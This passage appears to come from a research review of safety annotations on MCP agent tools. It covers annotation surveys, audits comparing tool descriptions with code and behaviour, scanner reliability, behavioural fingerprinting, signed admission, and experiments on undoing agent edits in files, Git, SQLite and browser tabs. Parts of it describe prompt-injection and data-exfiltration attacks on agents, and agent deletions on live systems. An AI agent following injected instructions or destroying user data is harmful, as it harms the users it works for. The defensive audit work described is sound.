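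### A random draw of locally installed servers

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) studied servers that the census could not reach. The registry had grown to 24,135 servers by 22 August 2026. Of these, 7,258 were active, were distributed through npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, and exchanged messages with a client on the same computer. Afsar picked 400 of them at random, using a published seed so that others can repeat the draw. A test program then launched each server once and requested a list of its tools. It supplied no passwords and repaired nothing.

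Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) started and completed the opening exchange. Another 150 failed at that stage, 53 needed credentials, and the packages for two were unavailable. Because temporary faults counted as failures, the share of servers that can start may be higher.

The 195 working servers advertised 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotation. One server had no tools. Of the other 194, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Afsar found no server that annotated only some of its tools, but does not conclude that such mixed servers never occur. With none in a sample of 194, up to about 1.5% of servers could still be mixed, at the 95% confidence level, and an earlier unreleased run had reported four mixed servers among 214.

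Here, a server counts as annotating every tool if each tool has at least one field set. The labels may still be incomplete, and the author may not have chosen them for each tool. The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that authors make one decision about annotations for the whole server, or that the software they build with determines whether annotations are used.

This pattern also makes the 58.8% figure less precise than one might expect from a sample of 2,766 tools. Tools on the same server are not independent observations, so the sample is closer to 194 decisions of very unequal weight. The median server has 8 tools, while the largest has 300, nearly 11% of the total. The opposite choice on that one server would have moved the overall rate by about 11 percentage points.

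### Why the two surveys differ, and why curated samples look better

Removing one publisher from the census raises its share of unannotated tools from 26.0% to 47.2%, which closes about two thirds of the gap with Afsar's 58.8%. The remaining 11.6 points could reflect a real difference between remote and local servers, since the two surveys cover mostly different software. In the August snapshot, only 5.1% of registered servers were available in both forms. But a single 300-tool server could also produce a gap of about that size, so these data can't establish that developers of local servers label a smaller share of their tools.

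The results are also uncertain because many servers did not respond. Nearly half of the remote addresses failed to connect, and just over half of the local servers never produced a tool list. Their tool labels are unknown, although an abandoned server can do no harm unless someone gets it running. The mix of registered servers is also changing quickly. Between mid-July and late August, the share available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, while the share of the kind that Afsar could test fell from 35.1% to 30.7%.

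The results depend on whether one counts tools or servers. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools were unannotated, and 62.9% of servers with tools annotated none of them. The second figure is closer to what a user faces when installing one server at random. In the census, counting by tool means that a company that generates thousands of similar tools is counted thousands of times. Neither survey weights tools by how often agents call them.

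Studies of hand-picked servers report better results than those of the registry as a whole. Afsar ran the same test program on 24 reference and popular community servers. Of these, 16 (66.7%) started, and 41.5% of their tools had no annotation. Selection favours such samples because people who assemble these lists tend to choose servers that work and include many reference servers, whose tools are usually annotated. With only 16 working servers, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

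The official registry is only part of what agents can use. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected listings from 17 marketplaces and reduced them to 124,267 distinct projects with public code. They extracted 1,328,233 tool descriptions from the code of 110,482 of these projects. The census total equals about 7% of that number, and the actual overlap is smaller because the code behind a remote server need not be public. Tang and colleagues sorted the tools by function but did not record annotations, so how most published tools are labeled remains unknown.

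### How many tools change anything

When a tool has no label, the user gets a question that is unnecessary if the tool only reads data but worth asking if it deletes files. Interpreting the surveys therefore requires an estimate of how many published tools act on the world rather than only read data.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest survey. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, which Stein collected from the code-hosting site GitHub and the Smithery marketplace. A language model classified 50.6% of the tools as perception tools, which access and read data, 13.4% as reasoning tools, which analyse it, and 36.0% as action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an e-mail. Fourteen people with relevant expertise each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81%.

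Weighting the tools by downloads raises the action share to 64.8%. That weighted share was 27% in November 2024, and most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a computer. The download figures are rougher than the simple count. They cover 3,854 of the servers and record installations, not calls. Stein also had to assume that each installation means one use of every tool on the server. If a package contained one search tool and nine editing tools, its downloads would count mainly as action even if people installed it only for the search tool.

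Stein's categories don't correspond exactly to `readOnlyHint`. For example, the taxonomy places memory tools under reasoning, although saving a note to memory changes stored data. The classification relies on published descriptions, so it too measures what developers say about their tools.

Smaller counts show the same pattern. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tested 627 Smithery servers and reports twice as many "stateless" tools, which only fetch or process data, as "stateful" ones, which store or modify it. It defines these terms for whole servers but gives the ratio for tools, so it is unclear exactly what the ratio measures. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry of reversibility classes, 203 of 536 tools (37.9%) change something. A reasonable estimate is that between a third and two fifths of published tools do so, although the share is likely higher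 among the tools people install most often.

If most published tools only read or analyse, then many of the unannotated tools, which make up half of the census outside the dominant publisher, are probably harmless. Their developers could spare users many questions by setting one field correctly.

Tool authors also leave most destructive tools unlabelled. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and used the code to identify destructive tools. They estimate that 70% of these tools (range 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step, and that another 20% (range 6% to 44%) have only the label. The ranges are wide partly because the researchers listed every tool in only 40 repositories. In those 40, they judged 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) destructive, far more than the 3.1% that tool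 authors labelled destructive in the census. However, the populations and definitions differ. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, though a tool author could fairly describe both as additive under MCP's schema.

### Comparing labels with a second judgement

Counting labels cannot show whether they are sensible, but comparing them with someone else's assessment of the same tools can show where to look. Waghmare and Sufi did this with their registry, which assigns each tool a class from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They translated each tool's annotations into a class by a fixed rule that assumes the annotations are trustworthy:

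- A tool labelled read-only becomes R0.
- Any other open-world tool becomes R4.
- A closed-world tool becomes R1 if its label is non-destructive and R3 if it is destructive.

Missing fields take MCP's defaults, so a tool with no annotations becomes R4, and no combination produces R2.

The comparison covers 481 of the 536 tools. Waghmare and Sufi could not confirm the annotations for the other 55 from the study's fixed set of sources, but those tools may still have labels. Each row below contains the tools in one draft class, and the columns show the class their annotations imply.

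| Draft class in the registry | R0 from annotations | R1 from annotations | R3 from annotations | R4 from annotations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 280 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 303 |
| R1, restorable | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 28 |
| R2, compensable | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| R3, hard to recover | 0 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | 10 | 4 | 11 | 73 | 98 |
| Total | 292 | 18 | 17 | 154 | 481 |

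The two classes match for 363 tools and differ for 118, or 24.5%. The annotations imply the more cautious class in 85 of the 118 cases and the less cautious one in 33.

Most of the agreement comes from tools that only read. The annotations give the same class as the registry for 280 of the 303 tools that the registry places in R0, but for only 83 of the 178 tools that change something. The registry places 80 tools in R1, R2 or R3, and the annotations match it for 10 of these and place 59 in R4. This is largely because the translation rule treats every open-world tool that isn't read-only as irreversible. The annotations contain nothing about recovery, so there is little else to base the rule on.

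Some of the differences would not affect what a user sees. Suppose an approval gate asks a person about any tool in R2 or above. It would make the same decision for 420 of the 481 tools with either source. With the annotations, it would ask about 41 tools that it would let through with the registry (22 in R0 and 19 in R1), and it would let through 20 that it would stop with the registry (two in R2, four in R3 and 14 in R4). The user would therefore get some extra questions, and some calls that might be impossible to undo would run without anyone seeing them first.

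Ten of those 14 tools are labelled read-only, and these deserve the closest inspection because a client is most likely to skip its dialog for a tool with that label. Some of the ten labels may be false. In other cases the draft class may be too high, or the label and the class may describe different properties. Under MCP's schema, a read-only tool is one that does not modify its environment, whereas R4 also covers disclosure, so a tool that passes private text to an outside service might be both read-only and R4. The registry also classifies a tool by its worst effect, which could come from an optional feature that the tool's author overlooked. For these reasons, Waghmare and Sufi present the 20 and the 41 as differences in policy, not as error rates.

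Their 20 servers include reference implementations and products from established vendors, and this kind of selection looked better labelled in Afsar's comparison. A random sample of tools could therefore produce a quite different table.

### The review of the draft classes

The draft classes are also an unreliable standard of correctness. Waghmare and Sufi prepared them with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 150 tools, also with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the draft; 67 were higher and six were lower. He left two payment tools unrated because he lacked evidence about how they work.

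That match rate does not measure the registry's accuracy, because nobody knows the correct class for each tool and either side could be wrong when they differ. For example, one AI suggestion rated a browser search tool as having no effect and missed an option that writes the results to a file. The sample is also unrepresentative by design. It includes every tool in R1 and R2, where judgement is difficult, but only 34 from R0, which makes up 62% of the registry and less than a quarter of the sample.

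The ratings also don't show independent agreement, because Sufi, a co-author of the study, was the only rater. He gave the first nine of the 148 ratings himself with explanations, one of them after an AI recommendation, and approved the other 139 in batches from AI proposals. Waghmare and Sufi therefore report none of the usual statistics for agreement between raters. They had proposed an experiment with three raters but did not carry it out.

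The review is more useful for showing where the ratings disagree. The draft placed 31 of the sampled tools in R1, and the review placed only two there. The number in R4 rose from 34 to 65. R1 is the highest class for which Waghmare and Sufi's software does not itself ask for approval, so the ratings were least stable in the class that most affects an agent's freedom to act.

This also affects the cross-table, because the 41 tools whose annotations seemed too cautious include 19 rated restorable in the draft. If the stricter ratings are right, most of those 19 do need a person's approval, and a gate that relied on the annotations would have correctly required it.

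## Audits that compare a tool's description with its code and behaviour

Waghmare and Sufi compared each label with another judgement about the same tool, which cannot show which of the two is right. An auditor gets better evidence by reading the tool's code, or by running the tool and recording what it changes. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a detector called DCIChecker to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with the tools' code.

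### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues represent a tool as a pair. *D* is everything the language model can see (the tool's name, expected arguments and description), and *C* is the code. Each side has a functionality, *Φ*, and a set of effects on the environment, *Ψ*. A tool is inconsistent if

*Φ*(claimed) ≠ *Φ*(actual), or *Ψ*(actual) ⊈ *Ψ*(claimed).

The second condition holds when the code has at least one effect that the description doesn't disclose. It is looser than the first. Functionality has to match in both directions, because an agent that picks a tool for something the tool can't do will fail at its task. For effects, the description only has to disclose every effect the code has, so it still passes if it warns of one that never happens. MCP's defaults also allow needless warnings.

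The definition covers seven kinds of inconsistency, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with variations on a file search.

| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
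| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared state change | Search local files by name | Also lets every user modify the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term |

A mismatch counts regardless of the author's intent, so a description that went out of date when someone added a feature counts the same as one written to deceive.

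### How DCIChecker reaches a verdict

DCIChecker first searches a server's Python code for the four usual ways of registering a tool. In one of them, the software development kit takes the description from the comment at the top of the function, so the tool has no description if the developer writes no comment. Shi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why 2,170 of the 19,200 tools they extracted (11.3%) had no description.

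The program then collects the code that the tool can reach, without running any of it. It starts at the tool's entry function and follows calls to the project's other functions, up to three levels deep. It leaves out general-purpose libraries, such as those for arithmetic. It also makes a separate list of sensitive operations, such as network requests, with any arguments it can work out. For `tidy_folder`, the collected code would include the branch that permanently deletes large files, unless that branch were more than three calls deep.

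A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) then compares the description with the bundle twice, using a direct prompt about whether the two are consistent and a reverse prompt about whether they are inconsistent. Shi and colleagues use both because models' answers tend to follow the way a question is framed. If both answers give the same label, including the same kind of inconsistency, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise it uses a further prompt to compare the two explanations with the definitions and choose a label.

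The framing makes a large difference to the results on 400 hand-checked tools. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt alone | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt alone | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both prompts with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The two prompts disagreed on 153 of the 400 tools. A company that asked a model only whether each description matched its code would have missed more than half of the inconsistent tools in this sample.

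### What the audit found

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.9% of the 19,200 it extracted and 11.2% of the 17,030 with a valid description and code to compare. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35.0%) had at least one flagged tool. The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools accounted for 60.3% of all flagged tools.

Most flagged tools misstate what they do. The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, is claiming a function that the code lacks. Undeclared side effects, the fault most relevant to safety labels, make up 24.8% of cases, or roughly 470 tools, which is under 3% of the tools compared. More tools may have undeclared side effects, because each tool is counted only under its main kind of inconsistency, even if it has several.

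The cases also vary in importance. One flagged description reads "Process some data", and the code only puts two values into a sentence. Another tool is described as showing a confirmation prompt for the user's approval before it submits an order to a financial exchange, but its code submits the order directly. Someone configuring an approval gate might decide from that description that a second prompt was unnecessary. A third tool appears to convert PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service.

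### Why the recall figure is too high

Shi and colleagues hand-checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, so the 400 were not a random sample of the tools audited. Two team members labelled each tool independently, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. DCIChecker had therefore caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, or 97.5%.

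In the full audit, though, passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so each miss in the sample stands for far more tools than each correct detection does. Applying the two error rates to the full numbers gives a different recall:

- Of the 1,907 flagged tools, 192 in 200 are truly inconsistent, or about 1,831.
- Of the 15,123 passed tools, 5 in 200 are inconsistent, or about 378.
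- Recall is therefore about 1,831 out of 2,209, or 83%.

This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses. The true miss rate among passed tools could plausibly be between 1% and 6%, which would put recall at about 67% to 92%. Precision stays at 96.0% because it is calculated only from the flagged tools. With the correction, about 13% of the compared tools appear to be inconsistent, slightly more than DCIChecker flagged.

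The same sampling distorts the comparison with MCPDiff, an earlier system by Li and colleagues. MCPDiff grades how well a tool's description matches its code on a four-level scale, and Li and colleagues applied it to 10,240 servers. Shi and colleagues had no usable public version, so they rebuilt it from the published method. Their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools, while DCIChecker found 192. But those 192 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them, so no other system could have found many more.

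A fairer comparison used 280 artificial cases, which the researchers created by altering tools whose descriptions matched their code. DCIChecker detected 263 and MCPDiff detected 112. DCIChecker still had some advantage because the alterations followed its own seven categories. MCPDiff mainly checks for behaviour that the description leaves out, and it did much better on those cases, detecting 38 of 40 data leaks and 26 of 40 state changes. Among general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep detected one of the 40 state changes and Bandit detected eight.

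### From descriptions to annotations

DCIChecker audits descriptions but not MCP's four annotations, so its results don't show how often `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint` is wrong. A tool can pass the audit and still have a wrong annotation. For example, the developer of `tidy_folder` could change its description to "moves old files to the bin and permanently deletes those over 1 GB" but leave `destructiveHint` set to false. The description would then match the code, but an approval gate that reads only the annotation would still let the call run.

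The method of collecting reachable code would carry over, as would the pair of opposed prompts. The question for the model would be narrower, and its difficulty would depend on the annotation:

- `readOnlyHint` is the easiest, because a single reachable operation that changes a file or database contradicts it, provided that the tool can really execute that operation.
- `openWorldHint` requires finding out whether the tool contacts anything external, which the list of network requests would often show.
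- `destructiveHint` requires telling additions from overwrites, and the same write command can do either, depending on whether the file already exists.
- `idempotentHint` requires working out what a second identical call would do, which may depend on how an outside service treats repeated requests.

Someone would have to measure the error rates again, because a method with 96% precision on descriptions may have a different precision on annotations. Reversibility would be even harder to check, because the bin's 30-day limit on keeping files is a setting on the user's system, which an auditor could not find by reading the code of `tidy_folder`.

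Besides the theoretical limits on code analysis, an auditor can read only the code that is available. Many tools pass a request to a company's online service and return the reply. The auditor can see that such a tool sends the word "archive" to the service, but can't see the service's code, which determines whether archiving keeps the record or removes it.

### Running the tool in a sandbox

A sandbox audit runs the tool and records its behaviour. The auditor starts the server, requests its list of tools, and calls each one with made-up arguments. Monitoring software outside the tool records which files it opens, changes or deletes, which processes it starts and which network addresses it contacts. If a tool labelled read-only deletes a file, the auditor can tell from the record that the label is false, without interpreting the code.

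Such a record would also show whether `tidy_folder` had moved a file to the bin or deleted it, because the operating system handles the two as different requests. The test would still need to include a file larger than 1 GB, which a tester is unlikely to think of without reading the code. Code analysis can find a branch that no test has triggered, and a sandbox can then confirm that the branch runs.

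Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared a static check with a dynamic one in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*. The static check searches code and descriptions for patterns such as a command that opens a file for writing. The dynamic check runs the server in a container, sends it hostile arguments, and records its requests to the operating system. They tried both on nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose.

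| Servers | Static check detected | Dynamic check detected |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| JavaScript | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The zero arose because the static check cannot yet read JavaScript, so it is little evidence about static analysis in general. The dynamic result is also weaker than it looks, because all nine servers were vulnerable and the test could not measure how often the dynamic check would flag a harmless one. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have been recording activity common to these servers, such as starting up, rather than the flaws themselves.

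In a much larger test, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) looked for tools that an attacker could combine to steal private data. It covered 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. A language model read the tools' descriptions, and three reviewers checked its conclusions. They identified 5,666 tools that appeared able to fetch outside content, read private data or send data out.

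Their dynamic verifier then tested these tools inside a real agent application. It typed a request naming the tool, waited for the agent to call it, and saved a log of the conversation. Where possible, the researchers planted recognisable fake secrets or marked web pages so that the log would show whether the tool had read or sent them. A model judged the logs, and three reviewers also checked its judgements. The verifier confirmed the capability for 1,062 tools, or 18.7% of those whose descriptions had suggested it.

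The other 81% were not all false alarms. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were difficult to obtain, others depended on databases or desktop programs that are hard to set up, and some would not run reliably. The 1,062 are therefore a lower bound on the number of tools with such capabilities. The verifier also relied on the agent's conversation log, which contains the arguments and the reply, so it would miss a file that a tool wrote without reporting it. The operating-system monitor that Huang and colleagues used could record such a write.

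Auditors often struggle to get servers to run. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 129,059 servers, of which 56,053 were distinct, and had 16,356 instances running and responding. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) compares the network access that tools declare with the connections they make in a sandbox, which is close to a direct test of `openWorldHint`. In its sample of 100 code repositories, dedicated MCP servers ran far more often than projects that merely included some MCP code, and Python and Go projects often failed because of missing dependencies or unusual packaging. Auditors therefore mostly test tools that start easily.

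Several recent systems use code analysis to choose which tests to run. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traces code paths through which an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, then keeps rewording its request to the agent until the input reaches that operation. Because it reports a flaw only after seeing this happen, it raised no false alarms on a set of servers without known flaws of this type. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a similar process for file access. Its scanner infers which files each tool should need, since MCP gives tool authors no field for declaring this. It then places test files outside that boundary and checks whether their contents appear in the tool's reply.

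A tool may also behave differently during testing than in normal use, so a clean result is weaker evidence when the tool's author has a reason to deceive.

### How reliable scanners are

Registries and companies often rely on automatic scanners because nobody can review thousands of tools by hand. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking MCP Security* that most knowledge of MCP's real-world risks comes from running scanners on a few cases, and that the reliability of the results is unclear.

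*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) measures the accuracy of one scanner. A reviewer examined 294 of its findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which it had found nothing. The reviewer judged 56% of the findings correct, counting undecidable cases as false alarms, which lowers the figure. No second person checked the labels. Because every class contributed the same number of findings, 56% isn't the precision a user would see if some kinds of alert are much more common than others.

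Scanners also disagree with one another. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on the 61,990 skills in an agent skill registry that all three had covered. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner but only 446 by all three, and 15,874 were flagged only by a scanner based on a language model. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners examine different features and apply different rules, but a company's choice of scanner would still largely determine which skills it blocked.

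Scanners that read only the published tool list cannot detect an attack that changes a tool's code but leaves its description alone. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested one such scanner, from Cisco, in its offline mode, on sessions with and without tampering by an attacker on an MCP server. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampering and 16.3% of those without, so its alerts were not useful for identifying tampering.

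Honest descriptions also leave out a lot. The system in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) predicts from descriptions alone how malicious instructions could pass through a tool. When evaluators compared the predictions with source code, they judged 24.5% implausible. Usually the tool's ordinary processing altered or discarded the malicious text, and whoever wrote the description had no reason to mention this.

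Most of these scanners look for vulnerabilities or malice rather than false labels. `tidy_folder` has no security flaw or hostile author, so a perfect vulnerability scanner would pass it.

### How audits go out of date

An audit's findings apply to the version that the auditor examined. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool's definition, code or behaviour is unchanged since someone approved it. A client can store a hash, a short value computed from the tool's definition, and compare it at each connection. This detects an edited description or annotation but not a change to the code behind them. Keeping an installed package at one version helps with the code, but some servers download parts of their program while running. The operator of a remote server can replace everything without the client's knowledge.

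Some servers go offline before they can be audited again. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third search, 41.6% were missing from the fourth, about three days later, though some may have been only temporarily offline.

ProbeID, a system that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ProbeID*, checks whether a tool still behaves as it did when someone approved it. It has three stages:

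1. At approval, it sends the tool a range of valid test calls, or probes, and stores the replies. It removes details that change every time, such as timestamps.
2. Before later use, it secretly picks some of the probes, sends them again, and scores each new reply from 0 (identical to the stored one) to 1.
3. It accepts the tool if the average score is low enough and otherwise declines to decide, so that a person or another check can take over.

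ProbeID can also pick out the approved tool from a group of imitations with the same description. The number of probes this takes depends on how differently the imitations behave. Let *γ* be the smallest gap between the average score of an imitation and that of the genuine tool. With *N* candidates and independent probes, the system chooses correctly with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of probes *m* satisfies

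*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2*N*/*δ*).

For a gap of 0.5, ten candidates and a 5% chance of error, 48 probes are enough. A hundred candidates require only 67. But if the gap shrinks to 0.1, ten candidates require 1,199 probes. An imitation that misbehaves only on rare inputs therefore takes many probes to detect.

Chen and colleagues used the probes to follow 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their replies while their version numbers stayed the same, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. These changes were not necessarily harmful, but they show that a tool's behaviour can change without a new version number. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced tools with altered copies. With 32 random probes and exact comparison, ProbeID accepted 0.6% of the replacements that the stored probes could expose. Two other replacements passed every time because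 no stored probe triggered the altered behaviour.

ProbeID compares only replies, so it cannot detect side effects that don't appear in them. If the developer of `tidy_folder` lowered the limit for immediate deletion from 1 GB to 10 MB, the tool would still report "412 files cleaned up", and its replies would match the stored ones. Probes are also real calls, so while repeating them is harmless for a weather service, a payment tool would need a test account. Behavioural fingerprints are therefore less useful for tools that change data or move money, whose labels matter most, than for tools that only look things up.

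A change to a tool's fingerprint, definition or version number is a good reason to repeat its audit. Some changes to a tool alter none of these, so an audit also needs an expiry date.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows who vouched for a statement, whatever the statement is about. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, uses signatures to decide which MCP servers an agent may contact at all. The server publishes a short signed document that gives its identity, its publisher, its version and the sensitivity of the data it is cleared to handle. Before the first tool call, the agent's software checks that

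- the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and the signer's key has not expired;
- this signer has the authority to grant that level of clearance;
- the signature matches the document;
- the clearance is high enough for the data involved;
- the document applies to the server's address, if it names any addresses.

If every check succeeds, the agent's operator knows who vouched for the server and for what level of data. None of the signed fields contains the server's code, a hash of it, or a statement about what any tool does. One optional field records a level of verification, but the admission check doesn't compare that level with any evidence. Metere states that admission alone does not stop a malicious server from misbehaving within the tools it is allowed to offer.

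The same system includes a stronger control, a list of permitted tools for each server. In Metere's example, an agent may use Gmail's tools for searching messages and writing drafts. If injected instructions lead it to request a tool named `delete_everything`, the agent's own software blocks the request before anything reaches the network. This works regardless of the tools' labels, because the software checks requests against the list. The list does not limit what a permitted tool does once called.

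Shi and colleagues recommend that registries require evidence of verification before publishing a tool, especially one with serious effects, and show users the tool's verification status. An auditor could provide this evidence in a signed report that includes a hash of the code, the test conditions and the date. Someone who installs the package can compute the hash and confirm that the report covers the same code. The hash doesn't give users of a remote server this assurance, because the operator could submit one program to the auditor and run another.

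## Recovery experiments and incidents

Reading a tool's code can show that it deletes a file, but finding out whether the user can get the file back requires making the change, attempting the recovery and comparing the result with the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi ran such tests on text files, Git, SQLite databases and browser tabs. In two widely reported deletions on live systems, on Replit in July 2025 and at PocketOS in April 2026, the outcome also depended on which interface the agent had used and on whether people knew that recovery was possible.

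### Restoring a file that someone has since edited

In the file tests, a test program made an unwanted edit to stand in for an agent's mistake. In some runs it then made another edit, representing a colleague's later work, before it attempted the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi compared three methods:

- A whole-snapshot restore writes back the copy saved before the unwanted edit, whatever the file now contains.
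- A guarded restore does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the unwanted edit.
- A three-way merge tries to remove the unwanted edit and keep everything else.

The merge compares the saved copy with the version the agent left to find the agent's changes, then compares that version with the current file to find later changes. Suppose the agent changes the delivery time in a document from five days to two, and a colleague then adds a paragraph about returns. The merge can restore "five days" and keep the new paragraph. If the colleague had instead changed "two days" to "three days", both edits would affect the same line. The program could not determine which text was right, so it would defer, leaving the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

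Waghmare and Sufi tried each method in four scenarios on four text files that differed only in their characters and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. In each scenario, a given method produced the same result on all four files.

| Scenario | Whole snapshot | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original file returns | Original file returns | Original file returns |
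| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work disappears | Defers | Removes the mistake and keeps the later work |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work disappears | Defers | Defers |
| No saved copy available | Edit does not run | Edit does not run | Edit does not run |

In the last scenario, the software fell back to the most cautious class and withheld the agent's edit, so the choice of recovery method made no difference.

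The whole-snapshot restore brought back the exact original bytes in all 12 runs that had a saved copy, but it destroyed a colleague's work in eight of them. A tester who checked only for a match with the original would give the restore a perfect score and mark down the merge for the file in which it kept the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi judge an undo by whether it removes the mistake and preserves later legitimate work. The merge did both in eight of its 12 runs with a saved copy, while the other two methods did so in four. Deferring protects the later work but leaves the mistake in place until a person can deal with it.

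The test program supplied all three methods. Waghmare and Sufi's classification software checks only for confirmation of a copy, so an organisation that relies on it must choose and test its own recovery method.

### Git and SQLite

The next experiment ran six published MCP tools, unmodified, on local servers. It had 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test data, and a full repeat from fresh data gave the same results. Two of the tools only read data, and they changed nothing.

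Waghmare and Sufi first defined "the same state". For Git, they compared the latest commit on the branch, the staging area (the changes selected for the next commit), the file contents, and the markers Git keeps during an unfinished merge. They left out Git's internal history of branch positions and any stored objects that no branch uses. For SQLite, they compared the tables and rows but not the layout of the database file.

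The table below covers the 12 scenarios that involve commits, new tables and changed rows. A "guarded" undo runs only if nobody has changed the relevant item since the agent did.

| What happened | Attempted undo | Is the mistake gone? | Does later work survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a commit | Soft reset | Yes | No later work |
| The agent made a commit while a merge was pending | Soft reset | Yes, but the merge markers are missing | No later work |
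| The agent made a commit, then a contributor made another | Soft reset | No | No |
| The agent made a commit, then a contributor made another | Guarded soft reset | No, it defers | Yes |
| The agent created a table | Drop the table | Yes | No later work |
| The agent created a table with automatic numbering | Drop the table | Yes, but an empty internal table remains | No later work |
| The agent created a table, then someone added a row | Drop the table | Yes | No |
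| The agent created a table, then someone added a row | Guarded drop | No, it defers | Yes |
| The agent changed a row | Rollback command | No | No later work |
| The agent changed a row | Guarded write of the old value | Yes | No later work |
| The agent changed a row, then someone changed another row | Guarded write of the old value | Yes | Yes |
| The agent changed a row, then someone changed the same row | Guarded write of the old value | No, it defers | Yes |

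A soft reset, which moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files alone, completely undid an ordinary commit. When the commit had concluded a merge, the files and staging area were also back in their pre-commit state, but the markers recording that a merge was under way were gone. If the user then commits again, the new commit will lack its link to the other branch. The registry's R1 class for Git commits therefore needs a condition that no merge is pending.

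The worst outcome occurred when a contributor had committed after the agent. "Back by one" then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, so the undo failed both tests. The contributor's file was still on disk, and an experienced user could probably find the missing commit in Git's history of branch positions, which the comparison did not cover. The experiment therefore shows that this command is the wrong undo in that situation, but not that the work was unrecoverable.

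Similarly, adding a file again after clearing the staging area does not always restore what the user had staged. Suppose a user stages one version of a file and keeps editing it. If the agent then clears the staging area and adds the file again, Git stages the newer version, and the user's original selection is lost. When the staged and working versions were identical, adding the file again restored the state exactly.

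In SQLite, dropping a new table usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, the internal table SQLite had created to keep count remained, empty, after the drop. This leftover table supports the registry's R2 class for creating a table. The scenario in which someone else added a row before the drop is more serious, because dropping the table erased that row and left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted.

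The tool that writes to a database saves each change permanently before it returns a reply, so when the test program issued the database's rollback command, there was no open transaction to roll back. The program could restore the old value only because it had recorded it beforehand. Its reverse update applied only if the row still held the value the agent had written, so it would not overwrite a later change to the same row.

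Of the six scenarios with later work, only the one in which another person changed a different row passed both tests. The database in that scenario correctly differed from its initial state afterwards, because it still contained the other person's change.

### Closed browser tabs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens to an unsent draft when an agent closes the tab that contains it. They built a local web form in five versions. Four used a plain text box and differed in how the page saved the text, and the fifth used a rich text editor that saved nothing. They then closed the tab and tried to recover the draft, either by opening the page's address again or by using the browser's command for reopening a closed tab. They tested each combination with two drafts and repeated each run once. Chromium and Firefox gave identical results.

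| How the page keeps the draft | Open the address afresh, any browser | Reopen the tab, Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, no saving | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box, storage for the browser session | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box, saving after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box, saving only the first edit | First edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
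| Rich text editor, no saving | Empty | Empty | Empty |

After Chromium and Firefox were restarted with the same user profile, only text that the page had saved permanently came back. With a separate profile, the text box was empty even on the page that saved every change.

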